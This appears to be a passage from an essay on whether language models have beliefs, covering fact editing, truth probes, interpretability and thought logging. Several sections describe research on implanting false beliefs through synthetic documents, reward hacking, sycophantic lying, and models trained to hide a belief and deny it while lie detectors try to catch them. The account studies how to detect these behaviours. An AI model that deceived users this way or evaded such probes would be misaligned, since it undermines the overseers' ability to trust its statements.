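The stool's answer stays the same because the change is at right angles to the stool's cue. But this change is 1.25 times as long as the simple one, which was just the table's cue, and it would have to be about seven times as long if the overlap were 0.99. A longer change disturbs more of whatever else the weights store. A real model stores far more facts than it has directions at right angles to one another, so the formula can only keep the average disturbance small.

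After one edit of this kind, the model usually gives the new answer to various wordings of the question and keeps most of its other answers. But when Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli made many edits to the same model one after another in 2024, it gradually forgot earlier edits and other facts, and then suddenly became useless.

In 2023 Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun found almost no relationship between where causal tracing had located facts and where editing the weights worked best. An edit could succeed in a layer that tracing had not picked out, probably because a change anywhere along the path from question to answer can override what comes from elsewhere. So a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited weights. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to find each belief in its own place, but Egan never required beliefs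 to be stored that way.

A more serious problem is that editing one fact often doesn't change the facts that follow from it. In 2023 Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and colleagues collected 5,000 edits and tested whether the models' related answers changed to match. If a model is edited to identify Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son, for example, it should also identify him as the brother of Johnny's daughter, Lily-Rose. The editing methods often failed such tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in only one direction. Editing a model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answers about Seattle's famous landmark.

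According to folk psychology, beliefs cause other beliefs. By this standard, ROME changes something smaller than a belief, more like a habit of answering questions about one subject. Still, people also fail to draw obvious conclusions. Ramsey and colleagues point out that someone can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and keep looking for them in the bedroom. Someone can have a belief despite a few such lapses, but if he never looked in the refrigerator, we would doubt that he believed the keys were there.

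### Teaching a model something false

A slower method, synthetic document finetuning, retrains a model on many documents that take a false claim for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two faster methods, persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit is a successor to ROME that restricts its changes to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the 24 false claims ranged from the plausible (a golfer rejected a move to a rival tour) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

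For each claim, the researchers first wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. Another model used this description to write about 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook pages. The researchers then trained the model they were studying on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each document, the model tended to bring up the false claim when asked about something else.

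One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model would use the claim and not just repeat it, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Models trained on documents generally applied the false temperature in such tasks, as did models given the claim in a prompt. AlphaEdit did badly, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest, though its task was harder because it had to build a whole story from single-sentence edits.

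The two successful methods, prompting and training on documents, differed in how well the implanted claim held up under pressure. In one test, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued with them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Having a different model reason for longer before answering also had little effect on its implanted beliefs.

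This supports the idea that a belief can be added and can then cause both behavior and other beliefs. But it took many documents about a whole imagined world, because one false claim leaves too many questions unanswered. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, doesn't settle whether a year is still the same length. So the researchers added something more like a chapter of a textbook than like the belief about Henry's keys. But a person told only that claim about gravity wouldn't know what to conclude about the year either, so part of the difficulty comes from the claims the researchers chose.

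The absurd claims were the least stable. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. This model is hard to describe in the terms of folk psychology, as was the man who knew that his office had moved but kept pressing the old button. An ordinary truth probe mostly classified implanted claims as true, except for the absurd ones, but a probe trained to detect implanted claims detected all but the most plausible.

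A belief about what is right to do may be harder to implant deeply. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in how answers are scored, and models that learn to do it sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents beforehand didn't prevent this. This is evidence that an implanted belief may not govern what a model learns next, though we would expect a deeply held belief to do so.

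Implanting one claim can also affect judgments about quite different things. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models to classify as real or fictional a mix of real things, famous inventions such as Hogwarts, and new inventions such as a mineral called orrenite. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became much worse at telling the real things from the invented ones. Their scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so those tests would have missed the damage. The first commitment clearly fails here, because Henry could misremember where his keys are and still know that Hogwarts is fictional.

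Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe any false fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tags, and tested it on new facts. On simple questions, the original model treated the tagged fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, but it abandoned false facts more easily when contradicted than models trained on one fact did. Sutradhar and Roger think larger models might be harder to convince, although Slocum and colleagues found that their own method worked at least as well on larger models.

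Adding or removing a belief in this model means changing one line of text. With the training settings that Sutradhar and Roger chose, the model no longer asserted the false fact when the tags were missing. This fits Henry's case better than any edit to the weights does. But the belief lasts only as long as the text is in the model's input, while Henry is supposed to keep his beliefs when he is asleep.

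## Whether language models mark statements as true

A model that reads "penguins can fly" has to represent what the sentence means, whether or not it takes the sentence to be true. People do the same when they follow a novel or listen to someone they know is lying. A system believes a proposition, rather than merely understanding it, when it treats the proposition as true, for example by relying on it to work out something else. So if language models have beliefs, something in their activations should distinguish the statements they take to be true from the rest. Since 2022, researchers have used probes to look for this distinction.

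### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false and give them to a language model one at a time. For each statement, they record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because activations at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The probe receives these activations and the label "true" or "false", but not the text of the statement.

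A linear probe works like a single unit in a network, except that it converts its weighted sum into a probability. For example, with weights of 2 and −1, activations of 0.6 and 0.2 give a sum of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The trained weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

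In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported an early success with a slightly more complex probe. They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of these from tables. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then made a false version by replacing the 1 with 34, a number from another row. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for one model, OPT-6.7b, and 83% for another, Llama 2 7B. When they showed OPT-6.7b a few labeled examples and asked it which statements were true, it got only 54% right.

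Some researchers had expected language models to keep track of truth because it helps with prediction. For example, a text containing the claim that the sun orbits the earth will probably go on to call it an old misconception. But a model could make the same prediction by keeping track of what most people believe.

Goldstein and Levinstein connect probes with theories on which a state represents something by carrying information about it. If half the statements are true and a probe is right about 83% of them, an answer of "true" raises the probability that a statement is true from 50% to about 83%. This is enough for theories that require only a higher probability, but not for the philosopher Fred Dretske's, which requires certainty under suitable background conditions. Even perfect information wouldn't amount to a belief, since a tree's rings carry information about its age and trees have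 no beliefs.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | Example of passing | Example of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A probe reads "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false, and does well on other facts the model should know | It gets about half of these facts wrong |
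| Coherence | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same score | "Seven is larger than two" gets a high score and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" a low one |
| Uniformity | One direction separates truths from falsehoods about both cities and plants | The direction works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
| Use | Reversing the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" makes the model recommend a newspaper for the rain | The model still recommends the umbrella, just as confidently |

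Accuracy is the easiest criterion to test, but the test requires statements whose truth value is settled and unambiguous. Among those statements, the true ones are also the ones most Westerners believe and the ones that are easy to verify online. A probe that detects common opinion could therefore score as well as one that detects truth. It would also do fairly well on coherence, because common opinion is roughly consistent.

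False beliefs can help show whether a truth probe detects what a model believes or what is actually true. Slocum and colleagues' probe classified most of the false claims they had implanted as true, so it was detecting something closer to what the model believed.

Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but researchers could then never read its beliefs about a question whose answer nobody knows. Use is the hardest condition to test, because what a system does with a belief depends on what else it is doing. Even a model trying to deceive someone does better with true beliefs.

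### Probes that failed on "not"

The experiments of 2022 to 2024 used models that are now several generations old, but later work still deals with the problem those experiments revealed.

In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt tried to find truth without any labels, by relying on coherence. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. If a probe gives these statements the probabilities *a* and *b*, its penalty is

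(*a* + *b* − 1)² + (the smaller of *a* and *b*)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 get a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.25. According to Azaria and Mitchell, the method was about 4% more accurate than asking the model directly.

But answers of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a penalty of 0.01, so the formula doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood. It also doesn't distinguish truth from any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added a fictional character's opinion to the prompts, and the method often picked out that opinion instead.

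In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes trained to detect true statements can fail on negated ones. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and trained them on statements that almost never contained "not". The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of the training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in general.

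### Two directions instead of one

Later in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that true and false statements form separate clusters in large enough models, and that a linear probe trained on one topic often works on others. One of their probes took its direction from the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. To test whether models use this direction, they asked a model whether "Paris is in France" was true, shifted its activations along the direction, and checked whether it became more likely to answer "false". Such shifts changed how likely models were to call statements true or false. This is evidence that models use the direction, but only when their task is to label statements.

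Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the difference in *Truth is Universal* (2024). Leaving out the average activation, their account is

activation = (truth × *g*) + (truth × polarity × *p*)

Here truth is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and polarity is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *g* is the general truth direction, and *p* is a direction whose link with truth reverses when the statement is negated.

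Suppose that *g* is (1, 0) and *p* is (0, 1), so that they are perpendicular and equally long. For the affirmative statements, the average true activation is (1, 1) and the average false one is (−1, −1). A probe that subtracts one from the other therefore points along *g* + *p*, or (1, 1). To get its score for a statement, add the statement's two activations:

| Statement | Truth | Polarity | Activation | Score |
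|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly but performs at chance on negated ones. If *p* were twice as long, the probe would point along (1, 2), and "Paris is not in Australia" would have the activation (1, −2) and a score of 1 − 4 = −3. The probe would then misclassify every negated statement. In general, its score for a true negated statement is the squared length of *g* minus the squared length of *p*, so we would expect accuracy below 50% when *p* is longer than *g*.

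Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem. The averages are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the probe points along *g* and gets all four statements right. A few negated examples aren't enough. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, negated statements made up about 3% of the training set. At that proportion, the simple probe in the example would score a true negated statement at 0.07 and a true affirmative one at 1.93, and a little noise would hide the smaller signal. Their own probes were more complex, but so few negated examples would have had little effect on their training either.

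*Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier using two directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also attribute the earlier failure to the probe rather than the model. When they both trained and tested a probe on negated statements, it did as well as on the originals. This agrees with the example, where the two negated statements are as far apart as the two affirmative ones.

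### Evaluating the claim before the negation

The lengths of *g* and *p* depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but scored about 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, they did well on both kinds.

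At layer 7, *p* accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *g* for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers *g* accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

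They interpret the early direction as the probe picking up polarity, but polarity alone couldn't separate true affirmative statements from false ones. The product of truth and polarity is 1 if the sentence is true with any "not" removed, and −1 if it is then false. "Paris is not in Australia" has a truth of 1 and a polarity of −1, so the product is −1, and "Paris is in Australia" is false. The early layers may therefore evaluate the claim without "not", or at least detect whether "Paris" and "Australia" go together, and the later layers may then take "not" into account.

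This still doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last layers of LLaMA 30B. Perhaps that older model handled negation less well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this on Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues report that the study found that truth directions generalized well across simple logical changes but less well to harder sets of questions.

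### When the wording or the question changes

Coherence can also be tested with changes other than negation. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged their words as the *Star Wars* character Yoda might ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score would mean that the probe couldn't separate true from false in that wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. Across the ten models tested, scores generally fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. With one kind of probe, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the most fragile.

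Scores fell at a similar rate for questions that the model could answer correctly in their normal form. So a model can answer a question correctly in one wording while its internal mark of truth is much weaker in another. This is a clear failure of coherence, though some of the altered texts were strange enough to confuse a person too. Haller and colleagues also read the activations only at the last token, so the information may have been elsewhere.

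The TruthfulQA dataset contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes trained on it started at 0.75 or higher. If truth probes detected common opinion, they should do badly where common opinion is wrong, so this result is some evidence against that explanation, unless the false answers also differ from the true ones in style.

Poulis and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the statement. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the direction for the fact alone. Different wordings of the question produced very similar directions. This looks less damaging to coherence than the typos, since a person asked to judge a statement may also do something she doesn't do when she just reads it.

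When the question was included, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" perfectly separated true statements about cities from false ones. Most people have no opinion about that particular sum, so the probe can't have been detecting common opinion. But the model was about to answer the question, and the probe may have been detecting whether the answer would be yes.

The probes did worse when the model had to keep track of several facts. One statement was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes trained on lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Arithmetic with three operations was also difficult. The accuracy requirement applies only where we expect the model to have true beliefs, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not have worked out these answers by the end of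 the sentence. Poulis and colleagues didn't check what answers the models would have given.

In 2025 Stefan Schouten and colleagues showed that adding a premise before a statement can change a probe's reading of it. Whether this is a failure depends on the premise, because a belief should change in response to evidence but not to an irrelevant remark.

### From facts to flattery

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether a model marks truth in the same way across different kinds of statement. It used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so a probe trained on statements like "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" could also classify statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".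 This is a problem for the idea that the direction marks belief, because nobody who knows the book believes that Frodo existed. The direction may instead mark something like being correct for the subject under discussion.

The same probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note in which the user claimed to be an expert and gave a different answer. The probes scored about 0.55 at distinguishing cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own. But some of these switches may have been honest changes of opinion, which a truth probe shouldn't flag. A person might also change her mind when someone with a doctorate in the subject disagrees with her.

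A probe trained on all the kinds of statement and lie together worked well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. But a joint probe can work well even if the model has no general mark for truth. Suppose the model marks true factual statements as (1, 0) and false ones as (−1, 0), and marks honest answers to users as (0, 1) and dishonest ones as (0, −1). A probe along (1, 1) then gives 1 for everything true or honest and −1 for everything false or dishonest, although the model uses two unrelated marks.

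The transfer between the five kinds is better evidence for uniformity because each probe was trained on only one of them. Ying and colleagues could also predict the transfer between any two datasets almost perfectly from the angle between the probes trained on them, once they gave less weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary.

### Whether the model uses the mark

To test whether a model uses such directions, Ying and colleagues isolated one general direction and several specific ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They shifted the model's activations along each direction while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

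Shifts along the specific directions raised the ratio of these probabilities by about 5% on average, while shifts along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects were small and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that the model uses only the specific ones, as in the example with two unrelated marks.

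If so, the direction that best meets uniformity does badly on use, and some less uniform directions do better. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, observe that a mind with a direction for truth that it rarely or never used would be very different from ours. But the test covered only one small model and short factual answers. It didn't measure whether changing the mark on one statement changes the conclusions the model draws from it, which is what the umbrella example requires.

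### Believing something and going along with it

A hiker may think a stream is probably clean and still boil the water. She plans her stops and fuel as if the stream were contaminated, because a mistake could make her ill. Philosophers say she accepts that the water is unsafe without believing it. Acceptance, as Michael Bratman describes it, depends on what is at stake and can change between situations. Belief responds to evidence and should stay the same when only the stakes change.

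Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A claim that a model merely accepts could meet much the same conditions as a belief, because it will also influence the model's output, fit with other claims the model accepts, and turn up in many subjects. Labeling statements true or false doesn't help, because a model might either believe the true ones or merely accept them. They conclude that researchers need to observe a model's behavior across many situations.

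Friedman and Duede are right about probes as researchers usually train them. But a researcher could test a probe by changing the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, then changing the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed. If the probe's readings changed with the stakes, it would be detecting acceptance. Friedman and Duede note that even designing suitable data for this test would be a research project of its own.

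Role-play provides a partial test, since a model playing a conspiracy theorist has to go along with claims it would normally reject. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. They tested eight existing probes, and many failed to flag the false answers, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. Some of the probes' earlier success may therefore have come from detecting prompts that call for lies. The probes might also track what the character believes. In that case, they would be detecting what the model accepts for the role, unless the model temporarily adopts the character's beliefs as its own.

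The difficulty remains in larger and newer models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One detector read the model's written reasoning, one used the probabilities of its answers, and two were activation probes. When a prompt gave the models a reason to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, after confirming the belief in each model's written reasoning. The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on these models. Only the detector that read the reasoning still did well, averaging 82% accuracy across lies and honest answers. It had an advantage, because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

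Slocum and colleagues' probe had an easier task than Cooney's, because their models asserted the implanted beliefs, while Cooney's models denied theirs. A lie detector would be useful when a model denies an implanted belief. A probe that detects a belief correctly only when the model states it adds little to asking the model.

### One axis or an inner sentence

Followers of Fodor sometimes say that to believe something is to have a sentence for it in one's "belief box", meaning that the mind uses the sentence as a premise. A truth direction looks a little like such a box, because some dimensions of activation space could represent what a statement means and another could mark whether the model takes it to be true.

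But a map can also have an axis for truth. Cottrell's network separated male from female faces, and nobody took this as evidence that it contained the sentence "this face is female". Similarly, a direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia" shows only that the model sorts whole statements, not that their representations have parts the model can recombine.

The change from *p* to *g* suggests that the model first evaluates a claim and then applies "not" to the result. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that probes worked better at later layers when statements combined more claims, which would make sense if the model evaluated the parts first. Researchers could test this by reversing the *p* component in an early layer while the model reads "Paris is not in Australia". If the model works out whether this sentence is true from whether "Paris is in Australia" is true,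 the *g* component in later layers should also reverse. Reversing *p* for one half of "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" should make the model mark the whole sentence as false but still mark the other half as true.

Success would be evidence that a model's judgments follow the logical structure of sentences. A map with one useful axis doesn't explain that. But success wouldn't prove Fodor right, because a similar reversal on the tensor grid worked without a symbol for John or Mary.

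## What interpretability should look for inside a network

A truth probe tests statements that a researcher has already chosen. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain in human terms what an AI system is doing, often start with less idea of what they will find. Much of their work involves looking for patterns of activity that represent concepts, such as cats, elections or the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers argues that researchers should also look for propositional attitudes, an approach he calls propositional interpretability.

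His main reason is that a list of active concepts can leave out what matters most. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system's attitude to a proposition matters too, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as a goal. Anyone checking whether a system is dangerous needs to know both.

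### A log of thoughts

Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging. A thought logger would take in the facts about a system's computation, including its weights and activations, and perhaps facts about its surroundings. It would then list the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, part of the log might look like this:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgment, with 80% confidence | If I move my queen to f8, I will win |
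| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

A complete log is impossible, because a single belief, such as that there are eight planets, implies endless others. Chalmers would therefore log only active attitudes, or the most important ones, or let researchers search for what they need. He would also like the log to include reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and mechanisms, by naming the parts of the network responsible.

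To fill in the log, researchers need a theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Most theories appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. If a unit is active whenever there is a cat in the picture, it carries information about cats. If activating it makes the system talk about cats or look for them, the system uses it to represent cats. Whether a state represents a goal depends mostly on use, but use doesn't settle every case, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same behavior. Nobody has built a general thought logger, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

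### Counting maps as attitudes

Chalmers agrees with Paul and Patricia Churchland that belief and desire are crude everyday categories, and he expects researchers to refine them. He therefore proposes generalized propositional attitudes, which can differ from ordinary belief and desire and whose contents need not be built like sentences. A mouse's map of its surroundings and a thermostat's setting therefore both qualify. Researchers can then study a system's models and goals without first deciding whether it has a mind.

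Chalmers concedes the Churchlands' point about format when he says that his program requires neither a language of thought nor a system built around beliefs and desires. He keeps only the claim about description, and he weakens it by allowing that some of the descriptions would be spatial structures instead of sentences. Paul Churchland could accept most of this without giving up anything he had argued for.

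One part of Churchland's theory doesn't fit even the wider category. When Cottrell's network places a photograph in the region for Mary, a log could record the judgment that this is Mary. The arrangement of faces that makes the judgment possible is harder to log, because placing Mary's face closer to Janet's than to John's is not obviously a claim about how things are, and it is hard to say which possible worlds it would rule out. A log could therefore list every judgment the network makes and still omit the knowledge that Churchland considers most basic.

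Chalmers has the stronger position on attitudes. Any theory that drops belief and desire still needs to distinguish a system that expects an earthquake from a system that is trying to cause one. He argues that notions close to "model" and "goal" will survive for this reason, and the Churchlands' complaints about folk psychology don't show otherwise.

### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, flipping any line of the opponent's discs they trap between two of their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then used probes to try to read the state of each square from the transformer's activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got fewer than 2% wrong.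 In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg got nearly perfect results from linear probes by testing whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white.

A network with two units shows why the question mattered. Suppose the first unit is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

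| Disc | Player to move | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | (1, 1) |
| White | Black | (−1, 1) |
| White | White | (1, −1) |
| Black | White | (−1, −1) |

The first unit alone separates "mine" from "yours". But the two black discs are at opposite corners of a square, as are the two white ones, so no straight line separates black from white, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four right. A probe with an extra layer can in effect multiply the two numbers, which gives 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. Truth probes had a similar problem with negation.

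Friedman and Duede take the Othello results as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. The warning is fair, but the network did contain the information that the first linear probes failed to find. "The disc on e4 is black" accurately described what the network represented, but it was a poor guide to how the network encoded that information.

The researchers also changed the activations for a square, for example from those for a black disc on e4 to those for a white one. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board. So the activations carry information about the board that the network uses. From this, Chalmers concludes that the network in effect has attitudes about where the discs are.

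It is less clear whether the Othello network has 64 attitudes, one for each square, or a single attitude to the whole board. The board can be written as 64 statements, such as "e4 is mine" and "e5 is empty", or drawn as one map, and both versions rule out the same positions. Probes can't decide between them, because a researcher who trains 64 probes will get 64 answers either way. Changing one square at a time doesn't decide it either, since a single marker on a map can also be changed on its own. A list could include "either e4 or e5 is mine", which a single map can't show, but this is never needed in Othello because the moves so far determine every square. A game with hidden cards would be a better test, since a good player has to keep several possibilities open.

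### Features nobody asked for

Unlike probes and causal tracing, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose the proposition in advance. It is a small network trained to reproduce a model's activations after passing them through a very wide middle layer. Training also discourages activity in that layer, so only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time. Each feature has a direction in the model's activation space, and the autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up the directions of the active features.

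Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for bridges, (0, 1) for fog, and (0.6, 0.8) for San Francisco. It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) from 3 units of bridge and 4 of fog, for a total activity of 7. But 5 units of San Francisco also give (3, 4), with a total of 5, so training favors San Francisco because it penalizes total activity. An autoencoder that hadn't learned the San Francisco direction would break the same activation into bridge and fog.

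The best-known example comes from 2024, when Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's responses constantly mentioned the bridge. Chalmers is impressed, but he notes that this feature can also respond to other bridges and that some features may not be concepts. For example, a feature for sycophancy may be active whenever the model flatters someone, but a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

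Results from 2025 were less encouraging. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that probes on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over probes on raw activations when training examples were scarce, mislabeled or unlike the test cases. A team at Google DeepMind found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes on autoencoder features, and gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. For one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features matched across runs. If the features depend this much on the starting point, it is hard to regard them as the model's own basic units.

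The first two results concern questions researchers already knew to ask, and labeled examples help a probe answer such questions. An autoencoder can still find something nobody thought to look for, so Chalmers considers it better suited to thought logging. But it mostly finds concepts, and a list of "John", "loves" and "Mary" doesn't show who loves whom. He suggests combining autoencoders with the binding methods behind propositional probes, but thinks this is a long way off.

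### Circles and curves

Some things take more than one direction to represent. In 2024 Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. On such a circle, each day is about 51.4 degrees from the next, so if Monday is at 0 degrees, Saturday is at about 257. Finding the day two days after Saturday means adding about 103 degrees, which makes 360 and leads back to Monday. When the researchers changed a model's position on the circle, its answers to questions like this changed too.

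An autoencoder might have a separate feature for each day, and a log might record the judgment that today is Saturday. Neither would show that Sunday lies between Saturday and Monday, which the model needs for the arithmetic. The features were useful, since Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping features that belonged together, but the circle explains the calculation better than the separate features do.

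In 2025 Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To write text in lines of a fixed width, a model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. Claude represented the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions, with similar counts close together.

"This line has 46 characters so far" describes one point on that curve well, but it leaves out the fact that a small disturbance is more likely to turn 46 into 45 than into 12. Churchland's account predicts this pattern of errors. Under Chalmers's wider definition, the log could record a position on the curve, perhaps with a margin of error, instead of a sentence.

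### Getting a sentence out of any format

Some newer methods turn activations directly into text. Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt and have the model describe it, or train a second model to answer questions about activations. They can also jointly train one network to describe an activation and another to reconstruct it from the description. Unlike a list of features, the resulting text can specify who did what to whom.

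These decoders produce sentences because researchers train them to. Given a point on the counting curve, a good decoder might write "the line is nearly full". A person could describe a photograph of a page in much the same way, even though the photograph isn't made of sentences. A successful decoder therefore supports the description claim, but it is no evidence that the model stores propositions or computes with them.

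Decoders can also produce false descriptions. Training two networks together provides a partial check, because a description that leaves something out should make the activation harder to rebuild. But training might produce wording that works as a code between the networks and misleads human readers. A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences, often with goals and probabilities included, but Chalmers points out that it can also misstate why the model gave an answer and leave out much of what led to it.

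### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method that finds single words. For every token in a model's vocabulary, they calculate which changes in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They average the results over a thousand texts. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian, so they call the method the Jacobian lens.

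Suppose a layer has two units. In one text, a small rise in the first unit raises the score for "spider" by three times as much, and in another text by the same amount, for an average of 2. A rise in the second unit raises the score by twice as much in one text but lowers it by twice as much in the other, for an average of 0. The lens vector for "spider" is then (2, 0), and an activation of (3, 5) gets a score of

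(2 × 3) + (0 × 5) = 6

The second unit drops out because its effect on the word depends entirely on the text. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens scores every token this way and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

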